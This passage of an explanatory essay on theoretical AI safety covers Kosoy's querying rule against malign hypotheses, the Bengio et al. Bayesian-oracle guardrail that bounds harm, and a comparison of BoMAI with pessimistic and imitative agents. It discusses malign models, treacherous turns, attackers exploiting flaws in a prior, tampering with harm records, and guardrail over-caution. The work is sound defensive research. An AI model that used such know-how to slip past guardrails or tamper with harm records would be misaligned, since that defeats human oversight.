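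Kosoy sketched a different rule in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose all hypotheses make definite predictions of 0 or 1, the true one has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and malign ones have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The agent drops every hypothesis below $\delta$. It predicts 0 if the hypotheses that predict 0 outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1. It does the reverse for 1, and otherwise asks the human. An answer that leads by more than $\varepsilon$ would still lead without the malign hypotheses.

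At first, each question eliminates a large part of the remaining weight. Once the total has fallen to about $\varepsilon$, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more. The number of questions is therefore about

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^k$, each extra bit now doubles the number of questions instead of multiplying it by 16. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for a deterministic human. For a person who sometimes acts randomly, he guessed that the number would be about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$, because malign models could shift probabilities slightly. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over.

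Christiano listed three open problems. First, the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more. Second, efficient learning methods, such as training a neural network, probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the serious ones could multiply the computation needed by the same ratio. Third, waiting for a human may not be safe if many well-behaved systems stop to ask at the same critical moment.

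Kosoy hoped to lower the ratio by changing the prior. Her proposed prior would favour simple laws of physics but allow a long bridge rule from the physics to the agent's inputs, if the rule was easy to compute. A simulation hypothesis would then gain little from having a short bridge rule. Christiano worried that attackers would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that reasoners who evolved in universes favoured by a flaw would tend to share the flaw and aim at similar universes, which means that many flaws wouldn't help them attack our universe.

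### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to a guardrail, a separate check on the actions that an AI system proposes. The guardrail keeps the hypotheses that pass the imitator's $\alpha$ test and asks each one how likely the action is to cause harm. It rejects the action if the highest answer exceeds a chosen threshold. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\text{truth})$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

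$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \ \le\ \max_{i\in I^\alpha} P_i(\text{harm})$$

A malign hypothesis can assign a low risk to a dangerous action, but the guardrail will still reject the action if the true hypothesis is in the set and puts the risk above the threshold. A malign hypothesis can also assign a high risk to a safe action, in which case the guardrail blocks the action and nobody finds out what it would have done. Bengio and colleagues describe excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

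Another version of the theorem covers data in which every observation comes independently from the same distribution. After some unknown amount of data, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. This doesn't help much against a treacherous turn, because no theory in this version can predict honest observations up to a certain date and different ones afterwards.

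In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The 1,024 hypotheses had equal prior weight. A guarantee with a 5% risk of error would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

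The guardrail needs information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce it to future work. They do consider that someone might tamper with the record of harm. A hypothesis about actual harm and one about recorded harm are then like $\nu^\star$ and $\nu^\dagger$, and the guardrail keeps both if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

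### Comparison with BoMAI

| | BoMAI | Pessimistic agent | Querying imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the guarantee | After an unknown episode | First step | First step |
| What it limits | Planning with a non-benign model | Causing an event for the first time | Events that the demonstrator would almost never cause |
| What must be on the list | The true world and mentor | The true world and mentor | The true demonstrator |
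| Further condition | Accurate non-benign models need more memory | $\beta$ close enough to 1 | $\alpha$ well below the true model's weight |
| Main cost | A sealed room and a mentor | Missed opportunities and a mentor | Questions to the demonstrator |

The two later designs replace BoMAI's assumption about memory with a condition on weight. This is an improvement here because the altered operator from the earlier example uses no more memory than the true model, but he can't push the true model out of the set unless malign models have enough weight. The condition also covers the early period, which BoMAI's theorem doesn't. But how small $\alpha$ or $1-\beta$ must be depends on the ratio that Christiano and Cohen couldn't estimate.

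The imitator needs the fewest assumptions about the world because it only has to model a person. It is computable if its hypotheses are restricted to programs that run in linear time. But it is designed only to do what the demonstrator would do, so a cancer researcher who consulted an imitation of a colleague would get the kind of proposal the colleague could have written.

The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one always earns twice as much as the other. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But 99% pessimism protects against malign models only if the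 true model and its gloomy twin still have enough weight to be in the set. If malign models lead by 100 bits, $1-\beta$ has to be below $10^{-30}$, and the agent can then exploit only patterns it can be almost perfectly certain of.
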